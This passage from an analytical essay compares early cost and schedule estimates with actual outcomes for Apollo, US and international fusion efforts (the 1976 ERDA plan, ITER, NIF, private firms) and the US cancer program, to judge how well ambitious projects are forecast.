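Seamans is also the main source for the next step. He recalls in his memoir, *Aiming at Targets* (1996), that preliminary studies showed NASA could do the job for $10 billion to $12 billion. The best documented version of that figure came too late to inform the decision. On June 16, 1961, three weeks after President Kennedy asked Congress to support a landing, a team under William Fleming finished a 510-page study that broke the work into 1,200 tasks and estimated a total of $12 billion. The team assumed immediate funding, no labor slowdowns and no major catastrophe.

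The usual series of estimates also leaves out the highest ones. According to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*, a history published by NASA, a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers estimated in December 1960 that Apollo, then a plan to fly around the Moon, would cost $8 billion and that a landing would cost another $26 billion to $38 billion. In April 1961 NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, told Kennedy that a crash program to catch up with the Soviet Union might cost as much as $40 billion. A week later NASA estimated the cost of its entire ten-year plan, including a first landing attempt in 1967, at $33.7 billion. That figure covers satellites, science and everything else the agency did, so it can't be compared with the cost of Apollo.

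Dreier's reconstruction gives three totals to compare these with. The direct cost was $20.6 billion, and the full cost was $25.8 billion. A wider total of $28 billion also includes $1.3 billion for Gemini and $0.9 billion for the robotic probes that scouted the Moon.

| Estimate | Amount | Ratio to direct cost ($20.6 billion) | Ratio to full cost ($25.8 billion) | Ratio with related programs ($28 billion) |
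|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1958 | $1.5 billion | 13.7 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Low's group, February 1961 | $7 billion | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| NASA studies, spring 1961 | $10 billion | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Fleming's team, June 1961 | $12 billion | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Webb, May 1961 | $20 billion | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Eisenhower's advisers, December 1960, low | $34 billion | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Eisenhower's advisers, December 1960, high | $46 billion | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

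Low's group priced only the spacecraft and rockets, at $7 billion, so none of the three totals matches its estimate in scope. Dreier's figures are $8.1 billion for the spacecraft and $9.4 billion for the rockets, or $17.5 billion together. The fair ratio is 2.5 overall, with 2.7 for the spacecraft and 2.4 for the rockets. The rest of the gap between $7 billion and $25.8 billion comes from what the group left out. Someone who needed to know what a landing would cost the country would count those omissions as errors, but better engineering estimates would not have fixed them.

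Fleming's team did include facilities, ground support and astronaut training in its $12 billion estimate, so the right comparison is with Apollo's full cost, which was 2.2 times as high. But the team assumed a different design, in which a giant rocket called Nova would fly straight to the lunar surface. NASA instead left the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon and sent down a small lander. According to another study that June, this approach might halve the size of the launch vehicle. The estimate was therefore too low even though NASA used a lighter design than the team had assumed.

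Two other adjustments are smaller. If the estimators used 1961 prices, inflation accounts for about a tenth of the final cost. The totals also cover six landings, when Kennedy had promised one, but the later landings added perhaps 5% to 15%. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts the cost through the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. The whole program cost $309 billion in the same dollars, or $338 billion with Gemini and the probes.

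### Whether Webb's $20 billion was a good estimate

The deadline for landing on the Moon seems to have alarmed NASA at least as much as the price. In the popular story, NASA's engineers were aghast when Webb doubled their price, but Seamans's memoir uses "aghast" to describe the reaction to a draft of Kennedy's speech from the White House. The draft promised a landing in 1967 and gave a price of $20 billion. Seamans explains in a parenthesis that Webb had put an "administrator's discount" on NASA's ability to predict costs, then describes Webb persuading the White House to change the date. Seamans's later book tells the same story and mentions only the date.

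The sources also disagree about whom Webb gave the figure to. Butts and Linton say he submitted it to Vice President Lyndon Johnson. Webb and the defense secretary sent Johnson a joint report on May 8, but neither Seamans nor Logsdon mentions a $20 billion total when describing the report. They record a request for an extra $549 million for NASA in the first year. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, which draws on Piers Bizony's biography of Webb, says Webb told Congress that Apollo would cost more than $20 billion. Kennedy gave no total for the landing in his speech. For the whole expansion of the space program, he asked for $531 million in the first year and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion more over the next five years.

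Bizony also reports that Webb objected to the engineers' $10 billion estimate because it assumed everything would work every time. They returned with $13 billion, and he went to Congress with $20 billion. His objection was sound, because Fleming's team, for one, had assumed there would be no major catastrophe, and in January 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts and delayed the program by more than a year.

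The objection was sound, but it justifies only having an allowance for failure, not its size. No surviving breakdown shows why the allowance should be $7 billion to $10 billion instead of $3 billion or $25 billion. Webb could not have worked it out from NASA's average overrun, because the agency was less than three years old and had finished very few projects. With estimates from $7 billion to $46 billion in circulation that year, at least one was likely to be close to the final cost. It is also unclear whether Webb meant to include facilities and salaries, which determines whether his estimate was 3% or 22% too low.

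NASA also kept the total closer to his figure by cutting test flights and eventually canceling the last three planned landings. Officials did not treat $20 billion as settled. In November 1962 the Bureau of the Budget expected Apollo to cost $16.4 billion through 1967, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. The following year the expected total was between $20 billion and $40 billion, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, another NASA history, and by 1967 TIME's *Space* was describing a $23 billion project.

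Webb also had a political reason to start with a high estimate. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* describes how he worried that Congress would lose interest once the sense of crisis had passed, and how he tried without much success to get a long-term commitment. An administrator in that position does better to name a large sum once than to return for more. Webb's $20 billion is best read as a shrewd guess about how optimistic engineers are. It supports adding a large margin to their figures, but one success cannot show how large the margin should be.

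Which Apollo estimate to use depends on whose judgment we want to assess. NASA's engineers underestimated the cost by a factor of about two to two and a half, when the estimate and the actual cost cover the same work. President Kennedy, who approved the program, had Webb's figure in a draft of his speech and was not badly misled. Congress heard a five-year sum in the speech and had to learn the rest later.

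### What the deadline and the money did

In both programs, meeting a deadline mattered more than the price. Congress so increased Apollo's funding tenfold in the first few years, and at its peak the program accounted for 32% of federal spending on research and development. NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, which is the usual pattern for a development project that gets money when it needs it.

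The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* argues that this early money prevented waste, because space projects without it leave hard problems unsolved, miss deadlines and end up costing more. That is plausible, but Dreier's comparison with Artemis, NASA's current lunar program, makes it hard to claim that Apollo's speed saved money. Artemis has received a fairly steady $6 billion a year and may reach its first landing, planned for 2028, for about $105 billion, roughly a third of what Apollo had cost by that point. The comparison cannot show that going slowly is cheaper, though, because Artemis inherited launch sites, can buy from a commercial space industry and has not landed yet.

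A deadline raises costs most clearly when it forces people to build before they have finished designing. The Manhattan Project built early on a huge scale, and Apollo did so to a lesser degree. Fleming's team had identified land and construction as the slowest tasks, so NASA chose its launch site in the summer of 1961 and its main rocket by the end of that year, before it had decided how to get to the Moon. It reduced the risk by choosing a rocket that would suit several routes. Apollo's ratio is lower than the bomb's, probably in part because NASA did not build three different Moon rockets at full scale to see which would work.

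There was also a limit to how much extra money could speed up Apollo. In 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, asked for over $400 million extra and told Kennedy that it could bring the landing forward. Webb refused to support the request, partly because he feared that an all-out rush would leave too little for other projects that Apollo depended on. Holmes resigned in 1963. His successor, George Mueller, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. Mueller gained time without a larger budget by accepting more risk and testing all the stages of a rocket together instead of one at a time. This cut the planned uncrewed flights of the Saturn V from six to three, and NASA ended up flying two.

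The lunar module, which carried astronauts down to the Moon's surface, was the last piece to be ready and was not fit to land until the summer of 1969. NASA's account attributes the delay to basic technical problems rather than a shortage of staff, and concludes that extra funding at any point would probably have made no difference. If that is right, Holmes's $400 million would have raised the cost of Apollo without making the landing happen any sooner.

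### Why these are favorable cases

Apollo's method was almost fully known. Low's group reported that a safe landing needed "no invention or breakthrough" and listed engines and spacecraft that would lead to one, several of them already under development. The engineers still underestimated the cost by half or more. Their ratio is a reasonable guide to how accurately skilled people estimate the cost of new engineering based on known principles when they face a deadline.

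The bomb was a harder case. In 1941 nobody knew within a factor of 50 how much uranium it would take, and the first chain reaction came only in early December 1942, two weeks before the $400 million estimate. But physicists understood enough to list every route worth trying, and the list was short enough for a rich country to pay for all of them. Funding every route works only when the right answer is probably on the list. A Manhattan Project for AI alignment would have to meet the same condition, which more money does not create.

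Success was also easy to recognize, because the bomb had to explode and the astronauts had to return from the Moon. The managers always knew the goal, so they could drop work that did not contribute to it, as Mueller did with test flights. They also knew when to stop, which is why both programs have a final cost.

Finally, people remember these programs because they worked, and a cost ratio taken from Apollo alone leaves out the Soviet lunar program, which failed. The Soviet Union knew the same physics and had put the first person into orbit, but its Moon rocket, the N-1, failed on all four of its launches and never carried a crew. An estimator in 1961 who looked only at the principles involved would have rated the two lunar programs about equally likely to succeed.

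## Judging an estimate when the money did not come or the plan changed: fusion

Fusion researchers are trying to produce energy as the Sun does, by merging light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which has to reach about 100 million degrees. Researchers either hold the hot gas, called a plasma, with magnets, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak, or use lasers to crush a small pellet of fuel so that it fuses before it flies apart. An experiment has an energy gain above 1 when fusion releases more energy than the heating put into the fuel. A power plant needs a much higher gain, because it must run its own magnets or lasers and still have electricity to sell. The final goal, which nobody has reached, is to produce electricity at a price that utilities will pay.

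Fusion in the United States did not get the rapid, very large funding that the Manhattan Project and Apollo received, so its supporters can argue that nobody has ever tested their estimates.

### The 1976 plan

The best-known of these estimates is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran the US government's energy research. The plan described five funding levels and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration plant, a working power station from which companies could design commercial ones. The totals below are in constant fiscal 1978 dollars and cover spending from 1978 until the plant starts.

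| Funding level | Demonstration plant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | No total |
| II. Moderate growth, one step at a time | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Level II costs more than levels III and IV because it takes longer. All three include the same main tokamaks, at $2.6 billion, and more than half of each total goes to annual laboratory operations. Finishing in 1993 instead of 2005 saves $1.9 billion in operations. Level V costs more because it builds extra machines in parallel. The total depends heavily on the completion date. By the end of level III, operations and equipment would cost nearly $600 million a year, so a ten-year delay would have added about $6 billion to a total of $15.5 billion.

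Congress never funded any of the levels that had a date. Spending on magnetic fusion peaked in the mid-1980s at about $470 million a year, or less than $300 million in 1978 prices. For 1984, level II called for $413 million, level III for about $650 million and level IV for just over $1 billion. By the late 1990s, annual spending had fallen to about $230 million, or less than $100 million in 1978 prices. The $790 million that Congress provided for fiscal 2024 was worth about $165 million in 1978 prices.

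Cumulative spending fell just as far short. From the start of its fusion program through fiscal 1990, the United States spent about $11 billion in 1990 dollars, or about $5.5 billion in 1978 dollars. That total was slightly less than level II required for 1978 to 1990 alone. By then, planners had moved the demonstration plant to the 2020s.

### Testing a promise whose condition was never met

Supporters of fusion often reprint a chart of the five funding levels with actual spending drawn far below them. They argue that the planners said what a power plant would cost and the country declined to pay, so the lack of a plant is not evidence about the estimate's accuracy. They can add that ERDA's planners foresaw this, writing that at level I "a practical fusion power system might never be built". Stephen Dean, who chaired the planning committee, republished the summary in 1998, the year a plant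 was due under level III.

The defense is correct that nobody can calculate a cost ratio for the 1976 plan. An estimate of the form "if the country spends X, it will get Y" is false only if the country spends X and does not get Y. But such an estimate also contains smaller claims, some of which can be checked even if the country never spends X.

One check is whether the estimate depended only on money. The fusion plan's estimate also depended on how well the experiments went. At level III, the planners gave a date of 1998 for average results, 1995 if the physics went well and 2005 if it went badly. They gave no date for a further case, in which poor results would lead the program to stop and reassess. They called the plan "a dynamic and living document" and said they could not quantify how the overall risk differed between levels. GAO was more skeptical in 1979. It found that fusion was still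 in basic research and that it was premature to assume that anyone had identified all the problems.

The parts of the plan that were funded provide another check. ERDA expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton to start in mid-1981, and it started in December 1982. It first used a full deuterium–tritium mixture in 1993, and in 1994 it produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, about a quarter of the heating power put in. The plan also included a large magnetic mirror, a different type of fusion machine. Its builders at Livermore, California, finished an enlarged version in 1986 for $372 million, but the government shut it down before it ran any experiments. The tokamak's late start suggests that the planners were mildly optimistic about engineering, and the mirror machine's shutdown supports the complaint about budgets.

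The 1976 estimate can be checked against the price of later machines. ERDA allowed $800 million, or about $2.6 billion in 2008 prices, for an experimental reactor that would produce net electricity, and $1.2 billion, or about $4 billion in 2008 prices, for the demonstration plant. ITER, the large experimental tokamak under construction in southern France, will generate no electricity. In 2001 its designers estimated that construction would cost €5.9 billion in 2008 prices, or about $8.7 billion at the 2008 exchange rate. Even before ITER's costs rose, its estimate was therefore more than three times ERDA's price for a more demanding machine. The comparison is rough, because ERDA budgeted most laboratory staff separately and ITER's seven partners divide the manufacturing in ways that raise its cost. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to believe $15 billion would have been enough. The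 1976 planners could be right that more money would have brought fusion closer and still have badly underestimated how much it would take.

### ITER's four plans

ITER comes closest to a funded test, although it covers only one step toward a power plant. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for at least 400 seconds, a gain of 10. The project began with a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the United States left in 1998 over the €10 billion price, the designers then halved the cost by making the machine smaller, and the United States returned in 2003.

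The partners signed their agreement in 2006 on the basis of the 2001 design. They have since replaced the cost and schedule three times.

| Plan | Cost estimate | Prices | First operation | Deuterium–tritium fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 design, used for the 2006 agreement | €5.9 billion for construction | 2008 | 2016 | About 2021 |
| 2010 baseline | €13 billion to €15 billion for construction, extrapolated | Mostly 2008 | 2020 | 2027 |
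| 2016 baseline | €18 billion to €22 billion up to first operation | Mixed | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 baseline | €5 billion more, with no total | Unclear | 2034 | 2039 |

The dates for first operation describe different events. Under the 2016 baseline, ITER would have made a brief, low-energy plasma in December 2025 and then closed for years while workers installed the remaining parts. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, later called that milestone "rather symbolic". The 2024 baseline drops it and starts operation in 2034 with a more complete machine, so the nine-year slip overstates the delay. The date for deuterium–tritium fuel is a better measure, because ITER needs that fuel to do its main job. That date was about 15 years away in both 2006 and 2024.

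ITER's cost figures also differ in what they cover. In 2016 an outside review confirmed that the first stage would need another €4.6 billion, but this covered only the central ITER Organization and included no contingency (Kramer 2016, *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats*). The components, which the members supply themselves, made up more than 80% of the total price.

Europe's share gives the most consistent series, because the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) breaks it down in 2008 prices. Europe pays 5/11 of construction costs, and the other six members pay 1/11 each. In the 2001 estimate, Europe's share was €2.7 billion, made up of about €1.7 billion for components and €1 billion in cash. In 2010 European governments capped their spending up to 2020 at €6.6 billion. About €0.7 billion of that was for administration and related projects that the first estimate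 had left out. The remaining €5.9 billion is 2.2 times the original share. Almost all the growth was in components, which nearly tripled to €4.9 billion, while the cash stayed at about €1 billion.

After the 2016 revision, the Commission expected to need another €3.8 billion by 2025 and €1.5 billion after that to finish construction. This brought Europe's total to €11.9 billion. Without administration and side projects, the total was roughly €10.6 billion, about four times the 2001 figure of €2.7 billion. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, reports a newer estimate of €25.8 billion from the European Court of Auditors, after a €4.2 billion rise. Comparing this estimate directly with the 2001 figure would exaggerate the overrun, because the newer estimate probably includes inflation since 2008 and may include years of operation.

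### Why nobody agrees on the total

Each member promised to deliver particular parts of ITER whatever they turned out to cost. The partners give each part a nominal value in a special accounting unit, worth $1,000 in 1989 prices, and use those values to divide the work fairly. A part's actual cost can differ from its nominal value because it depends on wages, contracts and exchange rates in each country. No central account adds up the actual costs.

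Anyone who wants a total must therefore extrapolate from a member whose costs are public, and the result depends on which member they choose. If €6.6 billion is Europe's 5/11 share, construction costs €14.5 billion. Kramer reports that the ITER Organization extrapolated from the American 1/11 share in 2016 and got $49.5 billion, which it called "highly inaccurate". That total implies an American share of $4.5 billion, but the United States was then estimating $6.5 billion, including a 50% contingency. Multiplying the full $6.5 billion by 11 gives $71.5 billion.

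In 2018 Paul Dabbar, the US Energy Department's under secretary for science, told Congress that ITER would cost about $65 billion, roughly three times ITER's official figure of $22 billion. ITER's officials vigorously disputed his figure, according to Scientific American's *World’s Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal*. Most of the difference arises because Dabbar's estimate assumes that every member pays American prices and sets aside an American contingency. This makes it a poor estimate of what the seven members will spend together, but it may be a better guide to what the United States would pay to build such a machine alone, which is closer to what ERDA was proposing in 1976.

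### Why ITER's cost grew

ITER's managers and funders mostly cite engineering and organizational causes. The Commission writes that the 2010 baseline rested on an immature design, and that constant design changes afterward caused delays and extra costs. The reactor building was affected most, because a change to a component inside it could also require changes to the walls and floors. Stricter safety requirements after the 2011 Fukushima accident added to the cost.

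The division of labor made this worse. The central organization ordered most of the design changes, but the members' own agencies had to pay for them, so the central organization had little reason to limit them. In 2015 the partners set up a reserve fund, funded from the central budget, to pay for such changes. They also cut the number of deputy directors from seven, one for each member, to two.

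Defective parts caused much of the next delay. Nuclear Engineering International reports that cracks in the thermal shields' cooling pipes forced workers to replace about 23 kilometers of pipe. Sections of the steel vessel that will hold the plasma arrived with edges up to two centimeters out of place, and crews had to lift one back out of the assembly pit for repair. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator also stopped assembly, partly because it doubted that the radiation shielding was adequate.

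Barabaschi (2026), in *ITER*, lists "organizational complexity and political compromises" first among the causes of ITER's high cost, ahead of technical complexity, rising requirements and the problems of building something for the first time. He thinks the partners could have built ITER faster and more cheaply. This gives defenders of the 1976 plan a reasonable reply, since a national program would have avoided some of these problems, though it would still have had to make new kinds of magnets and vessels.

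ITER also gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of money can delay a project. The outside review in 2016 assumed that members could pay whatever was needed and concluded that deuterium–tritium experiments could start in 2032. The final schedule, which fitted the members' budgets, put them in 2035. If the budgets explain that whole difference, they account for about three of the 14 years that the date had slipped since 2006.

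### Scoring well against a new baseline

Since ITER adopted its 2024 baseline, it has kept roughly to schedule and spent less than budgeted on the work it has finished. Its managers measure this with two indices. The schedule index divides the budgeted value of finished work by the budgeted value of the work due by that date, and a figure above 1 means the project is ahead of schedule. The cost index divides the budgeted value of finished work by its actual cost, and a figure above 1 means the work cost less than budgeted. Becoulet, of the ITER Organization, reported a schedule index of 0.99 and a cost index of 1.14 for 2024. For 2024 and 2025 together, Barabaschi reported a schedule index of 1.03 and a cost index of 1.15, so each €100 spent bought work budgeted at €115.

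Progress on assembly supports these numbers. The core of the machine consists of nine large sections, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that crews installed the sixth in July 2026, almost six months early. They placed the seventh on November 25 and 26, and the last two are due by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The ITER Council, through which the members oversee the project, again praised the project's progress in June 2026, according to ITER (2026).

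These scores show that ITER's managers can now plan a year or two ahead, which their predecessors often failed to do. They are of very little use for judging whether the original estimate was sound, because resetting a baseline turns earlier delays into part of the plan, as happened on a smaller scale with NASA's NISAR satellite. The 2016 baseline scheduled ITER's first plasma for December 2025. That month, ITER's schedule index was above 1 even though first plasma was still years away.

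A high cost index is also ambiguous, because it could reflect efficient work or generous allowances that planners put into the new budget after three revisions. Such allowances would be an improvement, but they would make the index partly a measure of caution. The work so far has consisted largely of repairs and repeated assembly steps, which get easier with practice. Starting up the whole machine and running it on tritium come later, and nobody has done either at this scale. The members have also not fully committed to paying for it. Barabaschi writes in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* that the Council has approved the cost profile only through 2028, subject to approval from the members' governments.

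ITER has started well on a new baseline before. At the end of 2017, its Council announced that the project had met every milestone for 2016 and 2017. Scientific American quotes Bernard Bigot, then director-general, telling American officials in February 2017 that progress was "on schedule". Two major parts that he expected to ship that year took until 2020. By November 2021 internal estimates put the delay at 17 months, and by June 2022 at 35 months, while ITER's public website still gave December 2025 as the starting date. Progress reports should keep showing the first estimate, so that a funder who reads that ITER is 3% ahead of its 2024 schedule also reads that it is 18 years behind its 2006 one.

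### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is a case where the cost of building a machine can be separated from the cost of reaching its goal. It fires 192 laser beams at a target holding a tiny capsule of fuel. Its main purpose is to help maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions, but it was also meant to achieve ignition, which in practice means getting more energy from the fuel than the lasers deliver to the target.

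In the 1990s the Energy Department expected to build NIF for about $1.2 billion and finish in the early 2000s. Livermore finished it in March 2009, and its final cost is usually given as $3.5 billion, 2.9 times the estimate. But that figure includes related research and equipment that the department had budgeted separately. The construction project, which is what the estimate covered, cost about $2.2 billion, or about 1.9 times the estimate.

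By 2009 the laboratory had the laser it had asked for, and it planned to reach ignition by the end of fiscal 2012. It failed because the capsules did not collapse as evenly as computer models had predicted. Ignition came on December 5, 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Running NIF and its experiments cost more than $300 million a year, so the extra decade cost roughly as much as the facility, and the construction overrun includes none of that spending. The cost ratio of 1.9 is a fair measure of the engineers' construction estimate, but estimating the cost of ignition also required a forecast of how long the physics would take, and that forecast was much worse.

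Ignition also fell far short of what a power plant would need. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid for that shot, nearly 100 times what the fuel released. By April 2025 the best shot had produced 8.6 megajoules, four times the laser energy that reached the target.

### Private companies' dates

Private companies now make the boldest promises. According to Feore, the European Union's research commissioner put global venture capital investment in fusion at €11.5 billion in December 2026. Some of these companies received the money they asked for, so their forecasts are easier to judge than ERDA's.

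Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spinoff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised $1.8 billion in 2021 to build a tokamak called SPARC, which it expected to reach an energy gain above 1 in 2025. At the end of 2025 the company was still assembling SPARC and had moved its target to 2027. Helion, a Washington State company, raised $500 million in 2021 and said its Polaris machine would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Polaris only began operating in December 2024. Both companies received the funding their estimates depended on and still missed their dates, although a slip of two or three years would be short by the standards of ITER or NIF.

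The more important dates are still ahead. Helion agreed in 2023 to start supplying Microsoft with electricity in 2028, and Commonwealth plans a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Other companies have promised commercially priced fusion power by 2040. Barabaschi told reporters in 2024 that he was "very sceptical" of that, and that he did not think companies could deploy fusion commercially by 2040 even if it were already proven (Science|Business, *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*, 2024). He has a stake in this, since a fast private success would make ITER look slow. The European Commission is more careful. Its strategy of December 2026 aims to have the rules and financing for commercial fusion plants ready by 2034, which Feore notes is not a target for generating electricity.

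## Judging a program that spent its budget and missed its goal: cancer and Alzheimer's disease

Fusion researchers can say that they never got the money they asked for. American cancer researchers received most of what their supporters requested in the 1970s, and by 2019 Alzheimer's researchers were getting more each year than experts had said was necessary. Neither group has reached its goal, and a shortage of money explains less of their failure than it does for fusion.

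### Slogans and official goals for cancer

In December 1969 a group called the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer told President Richard Nixon in a full-page newspaper advertisement that he could cure cancer. The group asked why the country didn't try to do so by its 200th birthday, in 1976. Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, said in the advertisement that researchers lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the Moon. The headline went well beyond the advertisement's evidence, which was that drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer and cause temporary remission in 17 others.

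Congress soon adopted the date used in the advertising. In 1970 both houses unanimously passed a resolution calling for a national crusade to conquer cancer by 1976, though it provided no money. Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, a history of the campaign, notes that nobody in Congress, the cancer organizations or the scientific community publicly called the idea preposterous.

The Senate had also appointed a panel of consultants, half scientists and doctors and half laypeople, led by the investor Benno Schmidt. In December 1970 the panel proposed an independent agency, modeled on NASA, to conquer cancer "at the earliest possible time". It gave no target date and warned against underestimating the difficulty.

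In his 1971 State of the Union speech, Nixon asked for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" (Memorial Sloan Kettering, *Mission Possible*). The law he signed that December, *The National Cancer Act of 1971*, was more modest. In it, the U.S. Congress kept the program inside the NIH, gave its purpose as advancing the national effort against cancer, and promised neither a cure nor a date. Nixon wrote in *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* (1971) that the rate of progress in medical research "cannot be predicted with confidence".

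Witnesses at the Senate hearings in March 1971 disagreed about what to expect. Farber called the conquest of cancer a realistic goal and predicted vast inroads in a relatively short time. The surgeon general, Jesse Steinfeld, warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". A senator asked whether cancer would have been conquered by then if an effort on the scale of the Moon program had begun ten years earlier. Robert Marston, the director of the NIH, said "absolutely no", because officials would have put the money in the wrong areas.

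A cure by 1976 was therefore the campaigners' goal. Congress endorsed it once but left it out of the law that funded the work, and the officials responsible for the program never accepted it. The public still judged the program by that goal. In an August 1975 clip shown by Retro Report, NBC News told viewers there was little tangible to show for the money.

### How much of the money arrived

The National Cancer Institute (NCI) is the part of the NIH that pays for most federal cancer research. The panel wanted the NCI's budget to rise from about $230 million in fiscal 1971 to $400 million in 1972, and then by $100 million to $150 million a year, reaching $800 million to $1 billion in 1976. Rettig writes that the panel arrived at these sums by "choosing the appropriate set of round numbers". The members had agreed on their recommendations nearly two months before they finished the scientific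 part of the report. When the panel's scientific coordinator presented the budget to the Senate, he offered no further justification, and few people thought it prudent to ask for one.

The table compares the panel's lower and upper paths with the appropriations that Rettig lists.

| Fiscal year | Panel, lower path | Panel, upper path | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $400 million | $400 million | $379 million |
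| 1973 | $500 million | $550 million | $492 million |
| 1974 | $600 million | $700 million | $527 million |
| 1975 | $700 million | $850 million | $692 million |
| 1976 | $800 million | $1,000 million | $762 million |
| Total | $3,000 million | $3,500 million | $2,852 million |

Congress provided 95% of the lower path and 81% of the upper one. Inflation reduced the program's buying power by more than the shortfall in appropriations did. Consumer prices rose about 40% between 1971 and 1976, so the $762 million appropriated in 1976 was worth about $540 million in 1971 prices. If the panel meant its figures in 1971 prices, the program was about a third short by the end.

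The panel said how fast to spend but not how many years a cure would take, so its budget contains no forecast to check. The closest thing to a forecast comes from Senator Ralph Yarborough, who set up the panel. He recalled experts at earlier hearings assuring him that $1 billion a year would bring an understanding of the cause and cure of cancer within a decade, or $10 billion in all.

The NCI's appropriations from fiscal 1972 to 2025 add up to roughly $180 billion in current dollars, or about $310 billion in 2025 prices and $37 billion in 1970 prices. The cumulative total passed $10 billion in 1970 prices in the early 1990s, around the time the American cancer death rate peaked. The institute has now spent nearly four times the experts' proposed total, but it has rarely spent $1 billion a year in 1970 prices, so a defender could argue that nobody has tried their plan at full speed.

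The people running the program soon stopped making such forecasts. In 1974 the President's Cancer Panel, which Schmidt chaired, said it was still far from being able to put "either a date or a price tag" on the conquest of cancer, according to testimony kept by the National Cancer Institute.

### What happened to the death rate

Cancer mostly affects older people, so an aging country will have more cancer deaths even if its medicine improves. The age-adjusted death rate removes this effect because it is calculated as deaths per 100,000 people with the mix of ages held constant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Panel Urges Full Overhaul of Cancer Research*, the United States had spent $23 billion since 1971 and the death rate had risen 7%. The American Cancer Society (2026) reports that the rate then fell 34% between its peak in 1991 and 2023, the latest year in its report. Together,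 these figures put the 2023 rate about 29% below the 1971 rate.

A reviewer could reasonably have called the program a failure in the early 1990s, but would see a large improvement today. Some of the difference reflects the time research takes to reach patients, but much of it has another cause. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), the society's yearly report, estimates that the decline averted 4.8 million deaths. It attributes the decline to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

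Goddard and colleagues (2024), including NCI researchers, did divide the credit among prevention, screening and treatment for five cancers (breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate). They modeled how many Americans would have died from 1975 to 2020 without improvements in all three, and estimated that the improvements averted 5.94 million deaths. Prevention and screening accounted for about 80% of these. The results for each cancer imply that about 57% came from less smoking, 23% from screening and 20% from treatment. Treatment's share would be higher across all cancers, because the five exclude leukemia, lymphoma and other diseases where drugs accounted for much of the improvement.

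The largest gain therefore came from something that doctors understood before the program began. In *Federal Support of Cancer Research*, a briefing paper for Congress, McKenzie (1971) reports the panel's own estimate that ending smoking would eliminate 15% of cancer deaths. Persuading people not to smoke was a known way to reduce cancer deaths, but there was no known method for finding cures. Comparing the whole fall in deaths with the research budget also credits the laboratories with the deaths avoided because fewer people smoked.

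Treatment may have mattered more in recent years. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* shows that the lung cancer death rate among American men fell 2.3% a year from 1999 to 2011 and 4.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, when new drugs were coming into use. The decline in men's colorectal cancer death rate slowed over the same periods, from 2.7% a year to 1.2%.

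Survival figures make the progress look greater. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Rebecca Siegel, who led the society's report, saying seven in ten patients now live at least five years after diagnosis, up from half in the mid-1970s. Siegel credits decades of research for most of the gain. But earlier detection raises this figure even when nobody lives longer. Someone who dies of cancer at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if doctors found the tumor at 64, but not if they found it at 67. The death rate doesn't have this problem, so it is the better measure of the program.

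### Later goals with dates

In 2003 the NCI's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He hoped that doctors could turn cancer into a disease that people live with, and did not promise to eliminate it. Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015. The age-adjusted death rate had fallen by about a sixth since 2003, which was real progress but far short of the goal. The NCI's budget lost about a sixth of its purchasing power between 2004 and 2015, but it is hard to believe that restoring it would have prevented nearly all the remaining deaths.

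The Cancer Moonshot, which President Barack Obama announced in 2016 and Vice President Joe Biden led, aimed to make ten years' progress in five. Congress authorized $1.8 billion for it over seven years, ending in fiscal 2023. The National Cancer Institute used the money for research on subjects including immune therapies, childhood cancers and shared data. Nobody had defined how much progress a normal decade brings, so in 2026 nobody can say whether the Moonshot met its goal. The program's $1.8 billion cost therefore can't be treated as the price of five extra years of progress.

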